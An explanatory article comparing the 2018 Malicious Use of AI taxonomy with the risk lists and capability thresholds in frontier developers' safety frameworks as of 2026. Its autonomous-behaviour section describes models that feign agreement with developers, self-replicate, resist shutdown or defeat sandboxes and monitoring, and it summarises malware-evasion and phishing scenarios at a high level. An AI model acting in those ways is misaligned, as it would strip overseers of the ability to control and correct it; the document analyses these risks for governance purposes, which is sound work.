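# AI misuse taxonomies from before 2022 and what became of their categories in frontier model assessment

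## How frontier models are assessed and how a risk gets onto the list

A misuse taxonomy sorts the ways people could deliberately use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm. Several groups drew up such taxonomies between 2018 and 2021, before the public had chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best known is the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which divided threats into three domains: digital security (attacks on computer systems), physical security (attacks in the physical world) and political security (attacks on a society's public debate and self-government).

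Since late 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published a different kind of list, which they use to decide which dangers to test a model for and when to hold it back. Governments have begun to write similar requirements into law. The newer lists are short, and most cover mainly cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that act or improve themselves without human direction.

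Frontier developers' risk lists add categories to the older lists as well as dropping some. Help with chemical and biological weapons was not a domain of the 2018 report and was added later. Some companies have removed political manipulation from their lists, while others include it. Six categories of misuse show the range of outcomes: cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, political propaganda and persuasion, impersonation and fraud, surveillance and repression, and autonomous weapons. What happened to each depended a good deal on which tests a developer can run and what conditions a risk must meet before the developer tests for it.

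### Models, tests and thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its generality makes its risks harder to judge. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares frontier models with nuclear power stations. A power station has one clearly defined use, whereas a frontier model has an open-ended number, so its developer has to look for dangers much more widely. The paper was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same ability is also often both useful and harmful. For example, skill in biological research speeds up drug discovery but could also lower the barriers to making a biological weapon.

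A misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. Developers deal with most misuse through a usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may do, which they enforce by monitoring use and banning accounts. For a few severe risks, they also publish a frontier safety framework that states which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a given level of ability, called a capability threshold.

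One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, the first threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. For these models, Anthropic commits to screening user inputs and the main model's answers with classifiers, which are themselves machine-learning models, and to exempting only trusted users. It also commits to having internal testers and outsiders who collect bounties keep trying to break the safeguards, and to maintaining security controls that protect its systems.

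Developers differ in how strictly their thresholds commit them to act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each domain. A model at the High level significantly strengthens an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. Safeguards must then be in place during development as well, and OpenAI must halt further development if it has not yet specified adequate ones. Anthropic's thresholds are less binding than they once were. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole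 industry, and it states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Developers run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For biology, for example, OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes how a particular kind of attacker could use the AI model to cause harm. It divides making a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts devise tests of the sensitive knowledge each stage requires, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. Other tests check whether the model can operate tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online.

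The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, rather than the product customers see. They run it at its highest settings with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), because an attacker would try to do the same. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the testers may also train the model further, since anyone who downloads it could do that. OpenAI regards any single round's result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a model after its release.

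OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores will indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or call for a slower study with human experts, outside evaluators or laboratory work. It weighs all the evidence, so test scores alone do not determine its conclusion. Company leadership makes the final decision.

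Tests of this kind can rule out a danger more easily than they can establish it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, says that some tests help to show that a model is below a threshold, but that passing them does not show that the model has reached it. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as having reached a threshold only because it could not rule that out. Ruling out a threshold also gets harder as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

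Most of these tests are meant to estimate uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had. The direct way to measure it is a trial that compares novices who attempt a task with the model's help to people who work without it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, reports that Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also describes tests of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biology tasks.

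The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. METR quotes Google DeepMind as using a baseline without generative AI. A model released in 2026 might add almost nothing to what the models of 2025 could do and still show large uplift against all three baselines. An advantage of a fixed baseline is that a dangerous capability still counts as uplift when every developer reaches it at about the same time.

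### The entry rules

Frontier safety frameworks leave out most AI misuse. The Frontier Model Forum says these frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features. The first is heightened marginal risk, which is the added risk a model creates beyond what existing tools already allow, so a model that only does the job of a search engine does not qualify. The second is severity and scale, meaning catastrophic potential, which the Forum explains as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The third is credibility, meaning a believable pathway from the model to extreme harm, even if that harm is unlikely. The fourth is velocity and irreversibility, meaning harm that happens at once or may be impossible to undo, typically with too little warning for a developer to react.

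OpenAI had published criteria of its own two months earlier, in April 2025, and acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly informed them. It sets thresholds for a capability only if the resulting risk meets all five:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
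3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: existing tools and resources, such as those of 2021, cannot bring about the outcome at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

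Four of these correspond closely to the Forum's features. OpenAI added measurability, and nuclear weapons show why it matters. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its Tracked Categories, which have thresholds, to its Research Categories, for which it develops threat models and tests but has not set thresholds. OpenAI said that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the matter outside a classified setting. It did not say which criteria the category fails, but two seem likely. The physical barriers weaken the causal pathway from a chatbot to a bomb, and secrecy makes a good test very hard to build. A risk can therefore lose its threshold even when everyone still considers the potential harm severe.

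OpenAI's "net new" criterion is broader than its name suggests. It counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not produce it at the same cost, and a capable assistant lowers the cost of almost any crime that involves writing, research or programming. Read literally, the criterion would admit many offences that long predate AI, so OpenAI has to exclude risks mainly by their severity and speed.

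The severity threshold varies widely between documents. OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is about ten times the Forum's. Anthropic gives no figure and speaks of existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The Forum's report cites two government definitions. Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. The definition used by FEMA, the American emergency agency, includes extraordinary disruption that severely affects "national morale" or the functions of government. FEMA's wording matters for the old taxonomies because it could cover a corrupted election, which a company that counts only deaths and dollars has no obvious way to include.

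The speed criterion excludes a different set of harms. A government that watches its population for twenty years may do enormous damage, but the damage accumulates gradually, and much of it can be done without a frontier model. Such damage might still qualify, since both documents accept harm that is either sudden or irremediable. The rule therefore leaves more room for judgement than the short labels suggest, and two developers could apply it honestly and produce different lists.

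In addition to the four features it lists, the Forum observes that jurisdictions generally acknowledge the risks that frameworks address, whereas cultural factors may shape how people perceive other AI risks. Hardly any government defends the private manufacture of nerve agents, but governments disagree sharply about what counts as propaganda or excessive surveillance. A company that sells in many countries therefore has reason to avoid a threshold that would require it to decide what counts. This explanation is an inference, and no developer gives it as a reason, but it is consistent with which risks the frameworks include.

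The rules also call for some caution because they came after the first policies. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its first framework later that year, while the criteria of OpenAI and the Forum date from 2025. At least in part, the criteria describe and tidy up choices that developers had already made. OpenAI did use its criteria to change its list, dropping persuasion and demoting nuclear capabilities at the same time. But the companies that wrote the rules must also meet the resulting obligations, and every added category brings further testing and possibly a delayed release.

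When deciding whether a risk belongs on the list, developers assess marginal risk by comparing a model with older tools. When deciding how much protection the model needs, they may instead compare it with what competitors have already released, which can loosen a threshold. The Forum notes that cautious developers who hold to a fixed standard may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. If they let the standard move with the market, however, each release can justify a slightly riskier successor, which the Forum calls "risk creep". OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires its board and its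 Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to explicitly approve a risk report when a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

### The lists as they stand in late 2026

METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023 and has tracked them since August 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. All twelve describe measures to prevent the misuse of a released model, and all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's use capability thresholds.

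Three threat models are the most common in METR's comparison: help with biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research and development (R&D). Some policies, though not all, also cover models that copy themselves between servers and earn money to sustain themselves, models that feign agreement with their developers' aims, or large-scale persuasion such as election interference. Cohere and NVIDIA depart from this pattern. Cohere lists malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, while NVIDIA lists persuasion and unlawful discrimination alongside the usual weapons. METR notes that both emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not limit themselves to catastrophic risks. In this small sample, neither company with a broader list has tied its items to capability thresholds.

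Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to an addition to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025), the new version adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains to the existing thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The framework divides its levels into two groups, one for misuse and the other for machine-learning R&D and misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

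OpenAI's case is less settled. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) stated that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). (Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models.) OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The five criteria above come from the April 2025 text, and the rewrite may change them.

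Two bodies of law now apply alongside the company policies. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define tiers for every systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both. It covers four risks and defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

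The table compares these lists. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are based on METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Developer or law | Document | Misuse domains | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
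| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, with separate thresholds for non-novel and novel ones | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation | Machine-learning R&D; misalignment |
| Meta, in METR | Frontier AI Framework | Chemical and biological weapons; cybersecurity | None |
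| Microsoft, in METR | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN; offensive cyber operations | Advanced autonomy, including AI R&D |
| Amazon, in METR | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN; offensive cyber operations | Automated AI R&D |
| xAI, in METR | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons | Loss of control |
| EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53, as OpenAI applies them | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation (no tiers yet) | Loss of control |

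Chemical and biological weapons are the only misuse domain that all seven developers share. All except Anthropic also have a cyber domain. METR still recorded cyber operations among Anthropic's threat models in December 2025, but the table of thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no row for them. Nuclear and radiological weapons appear on four of the seven lists. Only Google DeepMind has a level for manipulation. No developer has a domain for fraud, surveillance or autonomous weapons, although Anthropic names weapons development among the fields in which automated research could upset the balance of power. For now it tests only for the automation of AI research.

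The law is broader than most company lists in that it ranks harmful manipulation equally with CBRN. OpenAI's document describes this risk as including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI gives tiers for the other three risks but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", arguing that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than tests before release. It doubts whether measurable tiers, which the Code requires for each identified risk, are the right tool for manipulation.

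The agreement among seven companies and two legislatures on the shared domains is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is not fully independent. Developers borrow openly from each other. OpenAI credits Meta for part of its criteria and notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. According to GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, company frameworks also served as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If the first frameworks had left out a category, a later developer or legislature would have had to add it independently.

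### Autonomous behaviour

Every developer in the table except Meta has at least one domain that covers what an AI system might do by itself. The Frontier Model Forum lists CBRN, cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as three domains where consensus is emerging. It says that autonomous behaviour, unlike the other two, has no historical precedent and no established method of assessment. Its examples are a system that pursues objectives that emerged in training and that nobody programmed, and a system that improves itself too fast for oversight to keep up.

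Neither example requires a malicious person. A taxonomy of deliberate human misuse has no category for a model that pursues aims nobody gave it, so autonomous behaviour entered frontier assessment as a separate concern. OpenAI's framework uses different safeguards for the two kinds of risk. Against a malicious user, the company relies on refusals, monitoring and restricted access. Against a misaligned model, it looks for evidence that the model follows instructions reliably, that overseers would catch it if it did not, or that it lacks the ability or the access to do harm.

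Some risk categories cover both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI studies a model's ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative", and an instruction to do so would be misuse. Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D covers customers who exploit the model, employees who do the same with privileged access, and a model with dangerous goals of its own. Once a model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, the company requires protection against misuse before outside release and against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI. It requires the second because a model that can hack and can act for long periods without direction might defeat the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to watch for every other risk.

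OpenAI also applied its entry rules outside misuse in April 2025, when it split up its earlier Model Autonomy category. It set thresholds for self-improvement because it considered the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and measured it with distinct tests. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became Research Categories because their threat models were not yet mature enough.

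### Four survival statuses

The survival status of an old misuse category describes where it stands today, and there are four possible statuses. A category is tied to a threshold if a developer has set a capability level at which it must add safeguards or withhold the model. Biological weapons have this status at all seven developers in the table.

A category is measured without a threshold if developers or governments test or study it but no result obliges anyone to act. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons this way. It researches the threat and checks whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, but has defined no High or Critical level for them.

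A category is left to usage policies or law if a developer bans the use for its customers, or a statute bans it for everyone, and enforcement is based on people's conduct without measuring what the model can do. For example, OpenAI prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations after the fact. A category is absent if neither frontier assessment nor any usage policy or law aimed at AI covers it.

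The same category can have different statuses at different companies. Google DeepMind ties harmful manipulation to a threshold, while OpenAI leaves it to usage policies under its Preparedness Framework but names it in its legal document as a systemic risk, without giving it tiers. A category's status can also change over time, as it did for nuclear capabilities at OpenAI and cyber operations at Anthropic. The status records how an institution handles a danger, not how much harm the danger does. Anthropic says in its policy that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity threshold.

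## The 2018 Malicious Use report and its three security domains

The best-known early misuse taxonomy grew out of "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) combined the workshop's discussions with their own research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counts 26 authors from 14 institutions. The institutions included OpenAI, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security.

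In *Navigating AI Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Avin said that many people already worried about particular misuses but tended to stay within their own fields, and that AI researchers had too few channels to cybersecurity experts or political scientists. He and Brundage wanted to start from the technology and ask what harmful actions it made possible in every field. They chose misuse over accidents because good technical reports on accidents already existed. In his slides for a March 2018 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Avin placed the report under near-term malicious use and put *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents, in the neighbouring box.

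The choice of workshop participants probably shaped the taxonomy. Brundage and Avin describe them as experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, lethal autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page about the workshop omits drones and autonomous weapons and adds AI governance and law enforcement. On both lists, most of the specialities belong to one of the report's three domains. Of the 36 participants the report names, only Guy Collyer, of the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction, was affiliated with a group devoted to biological risk.

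On the first day, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed domains and scenarios, and finally possible defences. A smaller group met on the second day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others drafted the text and sent it to all attendees and other experts. According to GovAI's page for *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, hundreds of news providers covered the report.

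### From properties of AI to kinds of threat

Brundage and colleagues begin with six properties of AI and use them to derive how threats are likely to change. The first is dual use, meaning that the same ability can be used for good or bad ends. A program that finds software flaws is useful both to people who want to repair them and to people who want to exploit them, and a drone that delivers parcels may not differ much from one that delivers explosives.

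The second property combines efficiency and scalability. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is scalable if adding computing power or making more copies lets it do the task many more times. Facial recognition is both, since one system can watch many camera feeds for much less than the wages of the analysts it replaces. Third, AI can exceed human ability, as it already had in chess and Go. Fourth, it can increase anonymity and psychological distance. An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon, for example, need not be present or look at the victim. Fifth, AI spreads quickly, because researchers publish their methods and others often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Sixth, AI systems have weaknesses of their own. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, or craft an "adversarial example", an input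 that looks ordinary to people but the system misclassifies.

The Malicious Use report derives three effects from these properties. The first is that existing threats expand, because cheap and widely available systems let more people carry out attacks, let them attack more often, and make more victims worth attacking. Anonymity and distance may also make people more willing to attack. The report notes that even military drone operators, who still see their targets and pull the trigger, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, and it suggests that a restraint on violence might weaken if machines took over those tasks.

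Some new threats arise because AI can do things that people cannot. Most people cannot convincingly imitate a stranger's voice, but speech synthesis was already beginning to make this possible. AI could also control malware inside a computer with no outside connection, where no human operator can send it commands. Other new threats exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that victims use. A few altered pixels might make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, and an attack on one server that controls many autonomous weapons could make all of them fail at once.

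The third effect is a change in the typical character of attacks. The Malicious Use report predicted that, unless someone developed adequate defences in time, attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

### The spear-phishing argument

Much of the report uses the example of phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or money by posing as someone they trust. Ordinary phishing sends the same crude message to huge numbers of people. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, which works far better but takes skilled labour, because the attacker has to pick a valuable target, study that person's contacts and interests, and write something plausible. Attackers have therefore had to choose between scale and effectiveness.

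The Malicious Use report gives this reasoning in words, but a simple inequality expresses it. Let *c* be the cost of preparing one message, *p* the chance that it works, and *v* what the attacker gains if it does. An attack pays only if *pv* is greater than *c*, so the attacker should target only people for whom *v* is greater than *c/p*. Suppose, using invented figures, that studying a target takes $150 worth of labour and the message succeeds 30% of the time. The attacker should then ignore anyone worth less than $500. If software does the same work for three cents, anyone worth more than ten cents becomes a target. Cheaper labour therefore changes who gets attacked as well as how often. Avin told the Future of Life Institute that people who were never high on a criminal's list become targets simply because the cost is so low.

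The main evidence came from ZeroFOX, a security company. Its researchers built a system that inferred people's interests from their Twitter posts and wrote each of them a tailored message with a link that could have been malicious. Avin, quoting from memory, said that about 30% of recipients clicked, orders of magnitude more than for ordinary phishing. The test supports the claim that software in 2016 could write messages that got people to click. But a click is only the first step of a fraud, and the test did not measure how much money or how many passwords a criminal would have obtained.

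Brundage and colleagues apply the same analysis to most cyberattacks and to any physical or political threat that needs a lot of human labour, which makes spear phishing the model for the whole taxonomy. The analysis is weaker when something other than labour limits an attacker, such as a scarce material or a well-guarded building, because easier research and writing then help much less.

### Scenarios and attackers

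The report defines its domains by what an attack damages. Political security is the broadest, since it covers both public debate and a society's ability to carry out just policies legitimately. The report acknowledges that the domains overlap. For example, hacking a car can make it crash, and an assassination can have a political aim.

For each domain, the Malicious Use report lists possible misuses and includes at least one short story. These scenarios are not meant as forecasts, and the report warns that some might not be technically possible within five years. The table gives a selection, with the attacker marked "unspecified" where the scenario names none.

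| Domain | Scenario | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Software studies a woman's online profile and chooses a model-train advert as bait; malware in the brochure steals her login for a security robot | Criminals who trade in stolen logins |
| Digital | Ransomware that uses neural networks to find new flaws makes tens of millions of people pay €300 each | Organised crime groups in eastern Europe |
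| Physical | A bomb inside a commercial cleaning robot kills a finance minister | An unidentified buyer who paid cash |
| Physical | One person launches an attack with many armed autonomous drones | An individual or small group |
| Political | A prediction system flags a man who plans a protest, and police come for him at work | A state |
| Political | Realistic fake videos show state leaders making inflammatory remarks | Unspecified |
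| Political | Personalised messages try to sway voters in swing districts | Unspecified |
| Political | Ranking algorithms steer users towards or away from certain content | Media companies, or states that direct them |

### Digital security

The digital scenarios range from finding flaws in software to chatting with ransomware victims about payment. They again involve automating human labour. Cybercriminals struggle to recruit skilled people, and speed matters to them, so they have reason to automate whatever they can. Learning systems could also adapt to defences. For example, an attacker might produce many variants of a malicious program, submit each one to a public service that runs more than 60 security tools on it, and keep the variants that escape detection.

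Two of the report's authors, Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar of the security company Endgame, had helped build a model that generated internet addresses for malware to contact, which neither people nor machines could tell from legitimate ones. Anderson had also worked on a system that learned to alter malicious files so that antivirus software would miss them. Both were research projects meant to improve defences. The Malicious Use report identified no publicly documented use of AI in attacks by criminals or states, but noted that such attacks would be hard to recognise. It cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected AI to be used for attacks within a year.

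Full automation was further off. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs attacked one another's systems while defending their own. The winner then did poorly against human experts. The Malicious Use report predicted that such programs would improve, and that AI would also help defenders. For example, a large company can train one spam filter on data from all its users and use it to protect them all. Small firms, poorer states and individuals depend on such companies because they can seldom build their own defences.

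### Physical security and the many-drones argument

Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with human-piloted drones. When each drone needs a pilot, the size of an attack depends on how many trained people a group can recruit. If software handles the flying, navigation and targeting, one person can launch as many drones as he can buy and arm. Autonomy also makes coordinated swarms possible, because no team of people could choose a flight path for every drone in a swarm.

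According to Brundage and colleagues, the parts for a drone attack were easy to get. Anyone could find free code for detecting faces, planning routes and coordinating several robots, and Americans had registered more than 670,000 drones. In another of the report's scenarios, AI gives unskilled people abilities that once took years of practice, as a rifle that aims itself would. This is close to the novice uplift that developers now test for, mainly in biology.

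Physical attacks looked harder to defend against than digital ones. They can happen anywhere, while radar, nets and lasers are expensive and tend to protect only airports, military bases and similar sites. To defend a crowd against many cheap drones, the defender also has to stop each one without spending far more than the attacker did. The Malicious Use report described the supply chain as a more promising place to intervene. One company, DJI, sold about 70% of the world's consumer drones, so regulators could set standards for a small number of manufacturers, which they could not do for software that was already free online. Restrictions on explosives also offered some protection, since an attacker needs a payload as well as a drone.

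The argument about numbers is sound within its limits, but the report gives less support for its timing. It notes that much of robotics had advanced far more slowly than image recognition. Its evidence showed that armed groups wanted to use drones and that the components existed, but the prediction that someone would combine them was an inference.

### Political security

The argument about surveillance resembles the one about phishing. Many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens, but using it efficiently cost too much because people had to read the messages and watch the recordings. AI reduces that cost in two ways. It can help officials decide whom to watch, for example by mapping a social network to find the likely leaders of an opposition group. It can also pick out the few video clips that a human agent should review. A government could then watch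 far more people with the same staff. The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence adds that robots might help governments enforce compliance, which would connect the political and physical domains.

The Malicious Use report predicted that propagandists would use software to write false stories, run accounts that pose as voters, forge video, and choose the message and timing most likely to sway each person. Forged video would also allow people accused on the basis of a genuine recording to dismiss it as fake. In late 2017, while the report was being written, Reddit users began to share "deepfakes", pornographic videos with other people's faces swapped in. Reddit and other sites cracked down on them. The report said this had probably slowed the spread of the face-swapping tool, and cited it as evidence of how much depends on the platforms.

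The report is less definite about whether such propaganda works. In one passage, it states that political bots have demonstrated an ability to influence press coverage and political beliefs. Shortly afterwards, it says that how far bots succeed in shaping public opinion is unclear, though they contribute significantly to the spread of fake news. The second passage is more careful, since it is much easier to count messages than to find out whose minds they changed. Work on this category has faced that difficulty ever since.

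Even so, the Malicious Use report was particularly pessimistic about this domain. It expected people to be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers are from hacking, and it expected governments to weaponise whichever attacks proved hardest to defend against. Most of its remedies, such as authenticated video, forgery detection and better education, were meant for democracies. It considered preventing authoritarian governments from making full use of AI even more daunting.

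### What the authors chose to cover

The report considers only technology that existed in 2018, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. That period ended in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The report describes chatbots that could win a victim's trust through long conversations. But AI in 2018 consisted mainly of separate systems for separate tasks, so its authors had no reason to ask what a single general-purpose model could do for an attacker.

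The Malicious Use report covers machine learning as a whole, which may be its most important difference from frontier model assessment. In its drone scenario, the attacker uses a vision program from one source, navigation code from another and an aircraft from a shop. A company would learn little about that attack from testing its newest chatbot, even if it tested the model perfectly. The report's wide scope allowed it to include almost any misuse of AI, but it left no single developer responsible for most of them.

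Some proposals in the Malicious Use report nevertheless anticipate later practice. The report suggested that researchers assess the risks of certain work before publishing it, and that "red teams" attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. It also discussed "central access licensing", in which customers use a system over the internet without receiving its code, while the provider limits the volume of requests and forbids malicious use in its terms. This is roughly how companies now sell access to their chatbots and enforce their usage policies. The report did not propose capability thresholds, and it left open whether anyone could say in advance, with high confidence, which capabilities were ripe for abuse.

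The Malicious Use report defines malicious use to include all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and it judges harm from the victim's point of view. A government that uses AI against its own citizens therefore counts as an attacker, even if its laws allow this. Because the definition depends on intent, some cases are hard to classify. In early 2018 the press reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Avin told the Future of Life Institute that he did not know how to classify the case, because those involved might have disregarded the harm without intending it.

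Brundage and colleagues left out harm that nobody intends, such as biased algorithms and accidents, and indirect effects such as mass unemployment. They also excluded dangers that arise when several parties interact without malice. Their examples are competitors who cut corners on safety to get ahead of one another, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. They called these threats real, important and urgent, but beyond the scope of the report.

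The topics put to workshop participants included the ownership and regulation of advanced AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Some participants considered the concentration of power in a few organisations the biggest threat from AI. The report mentions their view in an appendix but excludes the issue as a systemic risk.

The 2018 Malicious Use report sets no minimum level of harm. Its taxonomy includes both password theft and the assassination of a minister, and it does not rank harms by severity, unlike a 2019 exercise on AI-related crime. Frontier safety frameworks start with catastrophic harm. The 2018 report gave the largest harms less attention, partly because it considered them the least likely. It reasoned that governments and large companies have the most to lose and will adopt new defences first, and gave the example of an attack on a facility that holds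 weapons of mass destruction.

### Where biology appears

That example is the closest the main text comes to treating chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as a threat. It concerns an attack on a facility, and the report never describes anyone using AI to design or make such a weapon. None of the scenarios involves a pathogen or a poison. The bibliography lists a 2017 paper on planning chemical syntheses with neural networks, but no scenario draws on it.

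Brundage and colleagues use biology as an example of how scientists can handle dangerous knowledge. They recall the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA, which promoted a moratorium on certain experiments and led to research on containment. They mention that in biotechnology some results are already assessed before publication, and very few of those are restricted. They also commend the debate on "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists make organisms more dangerous in order to understand them, as a model for deciding how much to disclose.

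Appendix B, which lists questions for further research, uses biology in the same way. It names biological engineering alongside chemicals, cryptography and nuclear technology as fields with long experience of dual use, and includes the question of which of their norms would suit AI. Elsewhere it cites the monitoring of fissile material and chemical plants as a precedent for keeping track of computing hardware. The authors plainly knew that biology could be turned into weapons, but they did not discuss whether AI might help someone do it.

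The report's five-year horizon may partly explain why it has no biological domain. The systems of 2018 could recognise images and win games, but none could guide a novice through laboratory work. The workshop's guest list may also have mattered, since a group with one biosecurity specialist was unlikely to produce such a domain. Neither explanation is certain, because the report gives no reason for the omission.

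### The authors' later careers

Three of the 26 authors worked at OpenAI when the report appeared: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. Clark and Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Amodei became its chief executive. Brundage joined OpenAI and led its policy research. Helen Toner, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, later sat on OpenAI's board. Allan Dafoe of the Future of Humanity Institute moved to Google DeepMind to work on the safety and governance of frontier models.

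The companies that wrote much shorter lists after 2023 had senior people who had co-written the longer list in the 2018 Malicious Use report. It is therefore unlikely that Anthropic or OpenAI left out surveillance and drone attacks because nobody there had thought of them. This does not show that these people changed their minds or made the decisions. Toner left OpenAI's board in 2023 and Brundage left the company in 2024, both before OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

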